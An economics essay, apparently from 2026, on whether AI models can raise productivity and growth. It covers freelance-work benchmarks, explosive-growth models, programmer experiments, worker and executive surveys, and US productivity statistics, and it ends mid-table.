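Computing power grew immensely after 1950, yet computers sped up American productivity growth for only about nine years. Anyone who expects more from AI has to explain how it differs from earlier computers and software. Optimists usually claim that AI can do whole jobs, that it spreads, improves and gets cheaper faster than earlier technology did, and that it makes research more productive. The claim about whole jobs matters most, because an economy that could build its own workers might grow in a way that no economy has before.

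### Whole jobs instead of single steps

A spreadsheet adds up the columns an accountant has set out. Older writing programs similarly filled in templates to report company earnings or baseball results. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast these programs with ChatGPT, which can write a story in the style of Edgar Allan Poe. Programmers had to write the rules for the older programs, whereas newer models learn patterns from huge amounts of text, so nobody has to foresee each request.

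*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder test, paid freelance work. Its 240 projects, most of them from professionals on the hiring site Upwork, include architectural drawings, product designs, animations and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633. An AI agent, meaning a model that can operate software and work through many steps on its own, gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

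In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

Part of this rise comes from better conditions for the agents. By July, testers were giving each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its drafts. But human evaluators still made the final decision, which matters because automated grading inflates scores. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI judge grade GPT-5.5's work, the judge passed 17.9% of the projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom,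 but the 3-D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

Mazeika and colleagues' index excludes physical labour, projects that require talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes some programming that their evaluators could not easily check, and this exclusion probably lowers AI's score. Its projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks are well defined and self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession.

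Staff at the research group Epoch AI tested AI models on their own jobs. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two earned 65% of the available marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a November test that included Fable 5.2, no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

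Unlike earlier software, AI can therefore do whole projects, but there is little evidence yet that it can do whole jobs. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, yet failed at some quick ones, such as transcribing music. Gaps like these could become the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 close to expert level at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

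### Speed of adoption

Earlier digital technologies spread slowly, partly because people had to buy equipment. Home broadband, for example, took about a decade to go from a small minority of Americans to a large majority. By contrast, anyone with a phone or laptop can try a chatbot immediately.

The computing power behind AI is also growing quickly. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites an estimate that the total power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, or roughly 130% a year, compared with 17% for American computer hardware in the early 1990s. The comparison favors AI, because businesses had already been buying computers for decades by then.

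The number of people who have tried AI is a poor guide to its effect on output, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as a programmer who works with it all day. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Baily and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which many large companies credited AI with lower costs in some departments, but 80% saw no tangible effect on company-wide profits. AI is easier to try than computers were, but there is much weaker evidence that firms are building it into their work faster than they did computers.

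### Speed of improvement

The price of computing power fell by at least 15% a year for decades, but AI appears to be getting cheaper much faster. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. If prices fell in proportion, the same task would cost 67% less every year. Anthropic charged 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, even though the newer model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, up from 17.9%.

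However, the newest models are still expensive to run on hard tasks. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for most other models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that Fable 5.2 is not worth its cost for many tasks.

Reliability affects the cost of a usable result as much as price does. Suppose a client spends $150 on every AI attempt and hires a person whenever the AI fails. At a success rate of 15.8%, the client spends $949 on AI for each usable AI result, more than the $633 an average project cost when a person did it. At 41.3%, that falls to $363. The client also has to pay someone to check the work, since a poor result can look convincing.

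Fast improvement on tests can also exaggerate progress in the workplace. Hong and colleagues note that test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on particular tests. Even real improvement is not enough to distinguish AI from earlier technology, because computers also improved enormously and the share of business income going to them eventually fell. AI's speed of improvement matters most if it lets AI do new kinds of work.

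### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

Baily and colleagues compare three kinds of invention. The light bulb made most indoor work safer and easier, so output per hour rose as workplaces installed it. Once they all had it, output per hour stayed higher, but the light bulb no longer added to its growth. The dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, represents general-purpose technologies, which affect growth for longer because they keep prompting further inventions. The microscope represents inventions in the method of invention, which can raise growth for even longer by making research cheaper.

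They conclude that generative AI has the features of both the dynamo and the microscope. As evidence for the dynamo, they cite AI's spread and improvement, the new products built around it, and case studies from four industries, including finance and health care. They also cite an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 56% faster. For the microscope, they use patents, companies' calls with investors, and the topics people ask chatbots about. Carollo and colleagues add scientific results such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids.

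Their confidence has varied. In 2025 they saw "substantial evidence" for both classifications. In June 2026 Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, found "clear signs" but expected the productivity gains to take a long time. By September, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), they called the evidence "suggestive".

Being a general-purpose technology like the dynamo would not make AI different from earlier digital technology, because Baily and colleagues also put the computer and the internet in that category. They add that AI must do more than replace the fading gains from earlier information technology to raise productivity growth. Earlier information technology added half a percentage point a year to growth in 1974–95. If a contribution of that size is now fading, AI would have to add about as much just to keep growth where it is. The comparison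 with the microscope, a tool for research, is a stronger reason to expect something new, but it depends on how much AI speeds up research as a whole.

### Workers that an economy can build

AI could make economic growth much faster by restarting a feedback loop that may have sped it up in the past. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that world economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. One explanation is that new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose, which broke the loop, and growth in the leading economies stopped speeding up. The loop could restart if extra output could pay for more AI workers.

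Data on ancient economies are poor, and a curve fitted to them predicts infinite output by 2047, so the history alone is weak evidence. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the argument with standard models of modern economies. An economy can use its output to build more machines, offices and power plants but not to produce more workers, so labour limits growth in a way that other inputs do not.

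The production function from growth accounting, Y = A × K^α × H^(1−α), has constant returns to scale, so doubling both capital K and hours H doubles output Y. Doubling capital alone raises output by 26% if capital's share α is one third. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year with 300 of capital, invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital each year to wear. With no new technology and no extra workers, capital grows to about 462 and output to about 115, where growth stops because investment only replaces what wears out.

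Trammell and Korinek consider what happens if machines can do everything that people do:

Y = A × K + B × H

Here A is the output that a unit of capital produces in a year by itself, and B is the output of an hour of human work. Returns to scale are still constant, but each new machine now adds as much as the last one, because it no longer needs a person to work with it. Machines can produce more machines, and the human contribution becomes a negligible part of the total. In the long run, even without new technology:

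growth of output = share of output invested × A − rate of wear

| Yearly output per $1 of machines | Growth, investing 20% | Growth, investing 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 3% | 11% |
| $1.00 | 15% | 35% |
| $1.75 | 30% | 65% |

The American economy now produces about $29 trillion a year with roughly $70 trillion of capital, or about 40 cents of output per dollar of capital. If machines did all the work at that rate, the economy would grow by 3% a year, which is more than the zero growth of the earlier example but far from explosive. Growth would speed up as machines improved. If output per dollar of machines rose by 5% a year, it would reach $1.75 in about 30 years, but at 1% a year it would take about 150.

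Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive growth sooner because they think AI workers could be very cheap. In their model, an economy that invests 20% of its output grows by more than 30% a year if an AI that does one person's work costs less than about $15,000. They estimate that it would cost about that much, based on the computing power of the human brain. If the brain does ten times as much computing, as some estimates suggest, the cost would be $150,000 and explosive growth would be unlikely at 2023 prices. But they expect the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would offset that tenfold difference in about eight years.

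The model also assumes that AI workers could manage with very little equipment. Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to AI workers and 30% to other capital. At $15,000 per AI worker, that leaves about $6,400 of other capital for each, compared with an average of about $424,000 per American worker. An AI that writes software may need little beyond computers, but one that builds houses needs tools, vehicles and materials. If AI workers needed as much equipment as people do, growth would be close to the 3% in the table. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that machines could replace people than the claim that growth would immediately reach 30%.

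### Land and energy

Even an economy of machines needs land and natural resources, which investment cannot easily increase. In Trammell and Korinek's model, natural resources receive a fixed share of income, and long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by that share. With a 5% share, TFP growth of 1% a year would produce output growth of 20% a year. In today's economy, where labour is the main input that investment cannot increase, the same TFP growth produces output growth of about 1.5%.

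Resources might take a larger share as they became scarce. At 20%, the same calculation gives growth of 5% a year. Trammell and Korinek accept that resources could eventually stop growth but doubt this will happen soon, because people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. Erdil and Besiroglu add that towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. If land use had to grow in line with output, output could grow roughly a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30% growth a year.

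These comparisons show that the resources are physically available, but an economy would still have to build the power plants and factories to use them. China's economy grew about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help double the faster rate, to about 30%. No large economy has come close to that, so construction may be a tighter limit than the supply of sunlight or land.

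### Regulation

Governments could slow AI by restricting its training or its use, and the huge data centres that train the largest models are easy to find, which would make restrictions easier to enforce. But Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards of AI would be so large. They point to Britain, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines and plans anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans by the 1840s.

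The example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad. It is less relevant to rules within a country, such as a requirement that a doctor approve each diagnosis or a lawyer sign each contract. These rules don't need worldwide agreement, and they could keep people in enough essential tasks to slow growth.

### Preferring people

Computers play better chess than any person, but audiences still pay to watch human tournaments. People may also prefer human teachers, therapists, carers and priests, however good the machines become. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that output could still rise greatly. If people kept a quarter of all tasks and the tasks were hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of one third), output would become eight times as large, or 32 times as large if people kept only 10%.

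An eightfold rise would mean growth of about 30% a year if it took eight years, and about 7% a year if it took 30. The calculation also assumes that displaced workers could move into the remaining human jobs and do them equally well. A preference for human services would therefore probably not prevent a large gain, though it could spread it over decades.

### Physical work

Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow progress in robotics one of the more compelling objections. If machines took much longer to learn physical tasks than office work, the gains would be spread over many years. They still expect growth to speed up as full automation approaches, because the last tasks to be automated are the ones holding back the rest. They think the delay between AI's first noticeable economic effects and full automation could be 30 to 40 years at most.

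Robots are also expensive. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an industrial robot for jobs such as spot welding at about $100,000. If half of all AI workers needed a robot at that price, the average AI worker would cost about $65,000 instead of $15,000. By their formula, the economy would then have to invest about 56% of its output to grow by 30% a year, more than the roughly 40% that the highest-saving East Asian economies have managed. But mass production could make robots much cheaper, and a robot that worked day and night could replace more than one person.

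Robot control is improving quickly, at least in simulation. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Robots that work reliably in real kitchens and on building sites would be better evidence.

### How likely is explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu think no single objection is likely to prevent explosive growth, but they give it only about an even chance this century, assuming near-complete automation. The two judgments are compatible. If five independent objections each had a 15% chance of blocking explosive growth, the chance that none did would be 44%. Davidson also considers explosive growth plausible but far from certain.

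Trammell and Korinek find no sign that such a change has begun. Machines still mostly complement workers, and there is little evidence in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment that machines are building more machines on a large scale. They warn that if AI automated research before production, growth could speed up with very little warning in economic data. If the change came through production instead, there should be earlier signs, because the economy would first have to build far more chip factories, robots and power plants.

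## Do time savings from AI become more output?

Economists on all sides accept that AI helps people finish some tasks faster, but they disagree about what happens to the time it saves. Someone who finishes a report an hour early can start another one, polish the first, wait for a colleague to approve it or read the news. National output is certain to rise only if people use the hour to produce more of what others want. Brynjolfsson expects firms to learn how to turn saved time into output. Acemoglu, Jones and Tonetti think the rest of the work will limit the gains, and Gordon doubts that AI can save enough time to matter much.

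### Experiments on single tasks

A Fortune 500 software company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant in stages, so Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. According to Alex Imas's research review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, updated to March 2026, the study covered 5,172 agents, and those with the assistant resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained 30% to 35%, while the most skilled gained very little and sometimes gave slightly worse answers. A resolved issue is close to a support desk's final product, so time saved there is nearly the same as more output. Output is harder to measure in most other jobs. The study first circulated in 2023, so its assistant ran on a model that is now several generations old.

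Software developers have taken part in more experiments than any other group. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Some developers got an early tool that suggested code as they typed. According to Imas, those who used it completed 26% more pull requests, which are packages of code changes that colleagues review before the changes join the main program. They also tried to compile their code 38% more often, but a smaller share of attempts succeeded, perhaps because they were testing the tool's suggestions.

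METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, got the opposite result in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks averaged two hours, and developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The sample was small, and the plausible range ran from 2% to 39% slower. METR (2025) thought the solid lesson was that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, and suspected that the slowdown might not hold for developers in general.

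The slowdown in METR's original trial has not held up. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and that 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect (38% less to 9% more time for the first group, 15% less to 9% more for the second).

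These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to the group without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) corrects for the missing tasks and developers with assumptions that deliberately favour AI, and estimates a speedup of about 20%. The keenest users could gain much more, but the experiment cannot measure their gains if they do not take part.

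The results also depend on which tasks researchers study. Nick Bloom of Stanford points out in *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026) that they tend to study jobs where large gains looked likely from the start. In an experiment with 758 management consultants, those using GPT-4 finished 25% faster and produced better answers on work that suited the model, according to Imas. On a problem outside its abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it, apparently because they trusted a wrong answer that sounded confident.

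A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening avoids two of these weaknesses because it didn't rely on estimates of the time saved and it checked the quality of the work. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to normal screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, compared with 109,692 in the other, and found 29% more cancers with AI. The time saved lets a hospital treat more patients only if its radiologists have other useful work that is limited by their time.

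### Twice as much code

Programming offers the best chance to see whether time saved on a task leads to more output, because software companies record almost every step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

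The company hit the target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests overall, so developers don't appear to have met the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Developers were active about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

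It is less certain how much of the doubling AI caused. Pull requests rose across the company, so He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers whose use of AI did not change in the same month. Their main estimate is that a developer's own use of AI raised pull requests by 46%. Two stricter methods give only 14% and 18%, though the researchers think these understate a gain that grows with experience. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Most large companies have a lot of old code, so their gains may be smaller.

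The extra code then needed review. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled the gap. Developers reverted changes no more often than before, which is somewhat reassuring, but bugs can take a long time to surface.

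He et al. consider this company close to a best case. It set no limit on AI spending, which for Claude Code alone reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. National accounts subtract purchases like this from a firm's contribution to output, so part of the gain shows up as the AI company's revenue. The code in a pull request also has to go through further steps before it reaches customers.

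### Fewer releases than code

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines public activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. The sample includes more than 100,000 developers and three kinds of tool: early ones that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task on their own. The study matches each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI.

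| Stage of work | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

A developer with 17 times as many lines of code ships 30% more releases. AI tends to pad programs with extra code, which explains some of the gap. Demirer and colleagues attribute much of the rest to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a version is ready. They use the shrinking gains to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. Their estimate is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy, and it comes from data on AI itself.

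A simplified version of their model shows how much this limits the gains. Suppose that releases need pull requests and human work on reviewing and launching. With an elasticity of 0.25, the weak-links formula becomes:

releases^(−3) = a × (pull requests)^(−3) + (1 − a) × (human work)^(−3)

Every quantity starts at 1. When pull requests rise to 2.5 and human work stays the same, releases rise to 1.3 if the weight a is about 0.58. The other rows use the same weight.

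| Pull requests | Human work on review and launch | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.34 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.84 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.24 |

Quadrupling the code that AI writes would add almost nothing to releases, while 50% more of the human work would raise them by about 40%. So the outcome depends on whether companies move the time developers save on writing code into the later stages, or find AI that can do those stages well. Brynjolfsson would expect both to happen eventually. The company that He and colleagues studied began handing review to AI within months, though nobody yet knows how good that review is.

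The 30% figure for releases may understate how much more software people get, because a release with twenty new features counts the same as a release with two. But it may also overstate the effect of AI, because developers often adopt a tool when they are about to start a busy stretch of work. Demirer and colleagues match people on their recent activity to limit this problem, but they still find that the early autocomplete tools raised commits by 36%, whereas randomised trials of similar tools found about 14%. Those trials covered corporate developers and not public projects, so the two numbers need not agree, but the difference is a reason to treat the larger estimates with care.

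Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store, Google Play and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since the middle of 2025, steeply on Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share never attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the value.

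The pattern is similar for books. New releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell, according to research by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel that Imas describes. Readers may still be better off because some of the additional books are good, but counting books or apps would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

### Speed and value

People also change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon that would otherwise have taken two weeks. But nobody would have built the dashboard without AI, so it probably wasn't worth two weeks of work, and counting two weeks as saved would overstate the gain.

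METR (2026) tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value by surveying 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. A threefold speedup is a gain of 200%, and the value figures are gains of 40% to 100%, so by respondents' own estimates, between half and four fifths of the speed gain did not become added value.

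Even the lower figures are doubtful. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people who like AI were probably more likely to reply. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial found that experienced developers were slower with it. METR's staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold rise on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident both had exaggerated.

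### Pay and hours in Denmark

If AI made workers much more productive, one would expect their pay or working hours to change. Denmark is a good place to look for such changes because researchers there can link surveys to official records of jobs and pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) does this for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI should affect strongly, including marketing, IT support and teaching, using records up to December 2024.

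Most employers in these occupations had taken some initiative on chatbots, and workers said the tools helped. Where employers provided a chatbot and training, 93% of workers had used AI on the job. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, for workers or for whole workplaces, and could rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT launched. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's writing or fitting it into existing procedures, and some of these tasks use up time that AI saved.

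The lack of a measurable effect on pay is weaker evidence against a productivity gain than it first appears. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at 3% and found that little of it reached pay. If employers passed on a third of a 3% gain, wages would rise by 1%, which is too small to detect in a study that can only rule out effects above 2%. Employers could also be keeping the whole gain as extra output, which pay records would not show. The study does rule out a large early transformation of these jobs by the chatbots of 2023 and 2024.

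Humlum has suggested that the saved time might disappear because many workers use AI without their employer's encouragement. He told Workplace Insight that employees in such workplaces have little opening to ask their boss for more work. They can finish early without telling anyone, in which case the saved time does not raise GDP. Employers who know about the savings can plan around them. In the Danish data, workers in firms with active chatbot initiatives were about twice as likely as chatbot users in general to report new tasks.

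### What companies report

Few executives have noticed AI raising productivity at their companies. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the businesses used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected output per worker over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment, according to the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. The executives who used AI themselves averaged an hour and a half a week.

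They expected larger gains over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4% as output grew 0.8% and the number of employees fell 0.7%. About half of the expected gain would therefore come from doing the same work with fewer people. This raises the company's productivity, but it raises national output only if the people who leave find other work, which is slower and less certain than giving them more work where they are.

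Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed nearly 750 American executives, who were more optimistic. They already saw positive effects and expected larger ones. But the gains that Baslandze and colleagues calculated from revenue and employment were smaller than those the executives perceived. For 2025, the calculated gains were roughly 0.8% in finance and highly skilled services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services, figures that Imas takes from an earlier version of the paper.

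The executives may be too optimistic, like METR's developers, or the revenue may come later. Revenue can also understate productivity gains. If AI helps every law firm draft contracts faster and competition then lowers the price of a contract, revenue per lawyer may not rise, although clients get more for their money. On the other hand, Baslandze and colleagues find that the gains come mainly from new products and reaching customers, not from cutting costs. If some of those customers came from rivals, adding up the gains would exaggerate the national effect.

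Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in Europe. They estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4% and did not reduce employment in the short run. Their estimate covers all kinds of AI, and its accuracy depends on how well they separated the effect of AI from the tendency of better-run firms to adopt it first. American manufacturers that adopted an earlier generation of AI became less productive at first, so gains of this size are not guaranteed.

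In the only randomised trial among these studies that followed whole businesses, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. Imas reports that revenues and profits did not differ significantly between the groups after five months. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained around 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost 8% to 10%. The weaker owners may have asked the wrong questions or followed bad advice.

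### From hours saved to national output

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have made the most direct attempt to turn time savings into a national figure. Every quarter they survey a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 and ask those who used generative AI at work in the past week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) explains how they used the November 2024 answers.

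1. Users saved 5.4% of their working hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.
2. People who did not use AI saved nothing. Across all workers, the saving was 1.4% of hours.
3. Users earn more than the average worker, so their hours count for more. Weighted by pay, the saving was 1.9%. This assumes that pay reflects what an hour of work produces.
4. Bick and colleagues multiplied by 0.57, Acemoglu's figure for labour's share of the cost of the affected work, and got 1.9% × 0.57 ≈ 1.1%. This assumes that firms have the same equipment as before.

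The savings have since grown to 2.17% of all hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service. With the same adjustments for pay and labour's share, that comes to about 1.7% of output. Acemoglu expected AI to raise TFP by 0.66% in ten years. If the survey answers were right and all the saved time became ordinary work, the gain would have passed his forecast in less than four years.

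The result of the calculation depends mostly on those two conditions, and the evidence on both is poor. People may misjudge the time they save. They may spend some of it resting or in meetings. They may fill it with work that matters less than what they did before, like the researcher with the dashboard, or produce drafts that wait for someone else's approval. The table halves the estimate for each of these in turn. The halving is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these effects for the whole workforce. The last column spreads the gain over the three and a half years from the launch of ChatGPT to the spring of 2026.

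| Assumption | Gain in output | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All the saved time becomes ordinary work | 1.7% | 0.5 |
| Only half of it does | 0.8% | 0.24 |
| That half is also worth only half as much as ordinary work | 0.4% | 0.12 |
| People have also claimed twice the time they really saved | 0.2% | 0.06 |

The top row would satisfy many optimists, and the bottom row nearly matches Acemoglu's forecast. Each of the assumptions that separate them is plausible, so people can accept the same survey and still disagree about whether AI's effect is useful or too small to detect.

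The survey understates some time savings. Its highest answer is "more than 4" hours, so a programmer whose agents did twenty hours of work last week is counted the same as someone who saved five. It also misses work that companies have automated completely, because no employee is left to report the saving. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, while the share they saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%. Time saved as a share of time spent using AI therefore fell from about 39% to 35%, even though AI models improved greatly. Better models may not yet have made the typical user any faster, or the survey may be missing the largest gains.

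Estimates of time saved also vary with who runs the survey. OpenAI's own survey of 9,000 workers at nearly 100 companies found savings of 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Saves Workers Up to an Hour a Day, OpenAI Report Finds*. The national survey found 2.2 hours a week, or about 26 minutes a day. Some of the difference is expected, because OpenAI surveyed workers at companies that had already bought AI on a large scale.

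*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, a later post by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), compares time savings with measured productivity across industries. Each additional percentage point of reported time savings was associated with productivity growth 2.7 points higher relative to the industry's pre-pandemic trend, as Quality Digest reports. The positive link is encouraging, but its size is suspicious, because saving 1% of people's time should raise output by about 1%. Workers may have underreported their savings, but more likely, industries that use a lot of AI were also speeding up for other reasons. The correlation was 0.32, so time savings account for only about a tenth of the variation in productivity growth between industries.

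### How much room is left

The national figure could rise a good deal even if AI stopped improving, because most people still use it for few of their tasks. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did with AI. The share of people using AI for a task they do was never above 70%, and it was 20% or less for three in five tasks.

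Whether someone uses AI for a task depends much more on the person than on the task. The task alone explains about 11% of the differences in use, and the task and the person together explain 44%. People who use AI for one part of their job tend to use it for others too. To check that this was not just because some people are more enthusiastic about AI, Bick and colleagues looked at workers whose other tasks happen to be ones that most people do with AI. They estimate that using AI for 10 percentage points more of one's other tasks raises the chance of using it for a given task by 5 to 7 percentage points. If that is right, use will spread as people gain experience, much as the delay theory predicts.

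Based on a widely used rating of which tasks suit AI, about 54% of receptionists should be using it, but only 8% do. The gap is similar for medical secretaries and bank tellers. Privacy rules, fixed procedures and a lack of training could all explain this, and employers can change some of these more easily than others. But people who have held back from using AI might also gain less from it, and they may know something about their jobs that the ratings leave out.

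### What would settle it

The evidence still lacks a randomised trial that measures whether time saved on tasks leads to more output for customers. A large employer could give AI and training to randomly chosen branches or teams a year or two before the rest, and then count what customers receive, such as insurance claims settled, patients treated or software in daily use. Payroll records would show the hours worked, so nobody would have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. The trial would need to cover whole teams, because when one developer writes code faster, colleagues can end up with a backlog of reviews. It would also need to cover several occupations, including some where AI did not look promising beforehand.

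If output per paid hour rose by about as much as individual workers speed up, bottlenecks would matter less than Jones and Tonetti think. If it rose only in teams that had also redesigned their work, that would support Brynjolfsson's view, and if it barely rose even in those teams, that would support Acemoglu's.

There is little time left to run a trial that keeps some people away from AI altogether. METR could not find enough developers willing to give it up for half their tasks at $50 an hour, and few companies would now ask a whole division to do without it for two years. A more practical trial would give every team AI and randomise something else, such as who gets the newest model or who has time set aside to reorganise. Giving newer models to only some teams would also provide more current evidence. The Danish records end in December 2024, and agents have become far more capable since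 then. Even the data from He and colleagues stop in April 2026, before the models that now lead the field.

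## Is AI visible in national productivity figures?

If AI saves people time and they use that time to produce more, output per hour should eventually rise for the whole country. American output per hour has grown faster in the 2020s than it did in the 2010s, but economists disagree about whether AI contributed much to the increase in growth.

### The record since 2019

Output per hour in nonfarm business grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Preliminary* (2026). An annual rate shows how much output per hour would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued, so it varies a lot from quarter to quarter. Compared with a year earlier, output per hour was up 2.1%. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 but only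 equal to the average since 1947.

| Growth, % a year | Output | Hours | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
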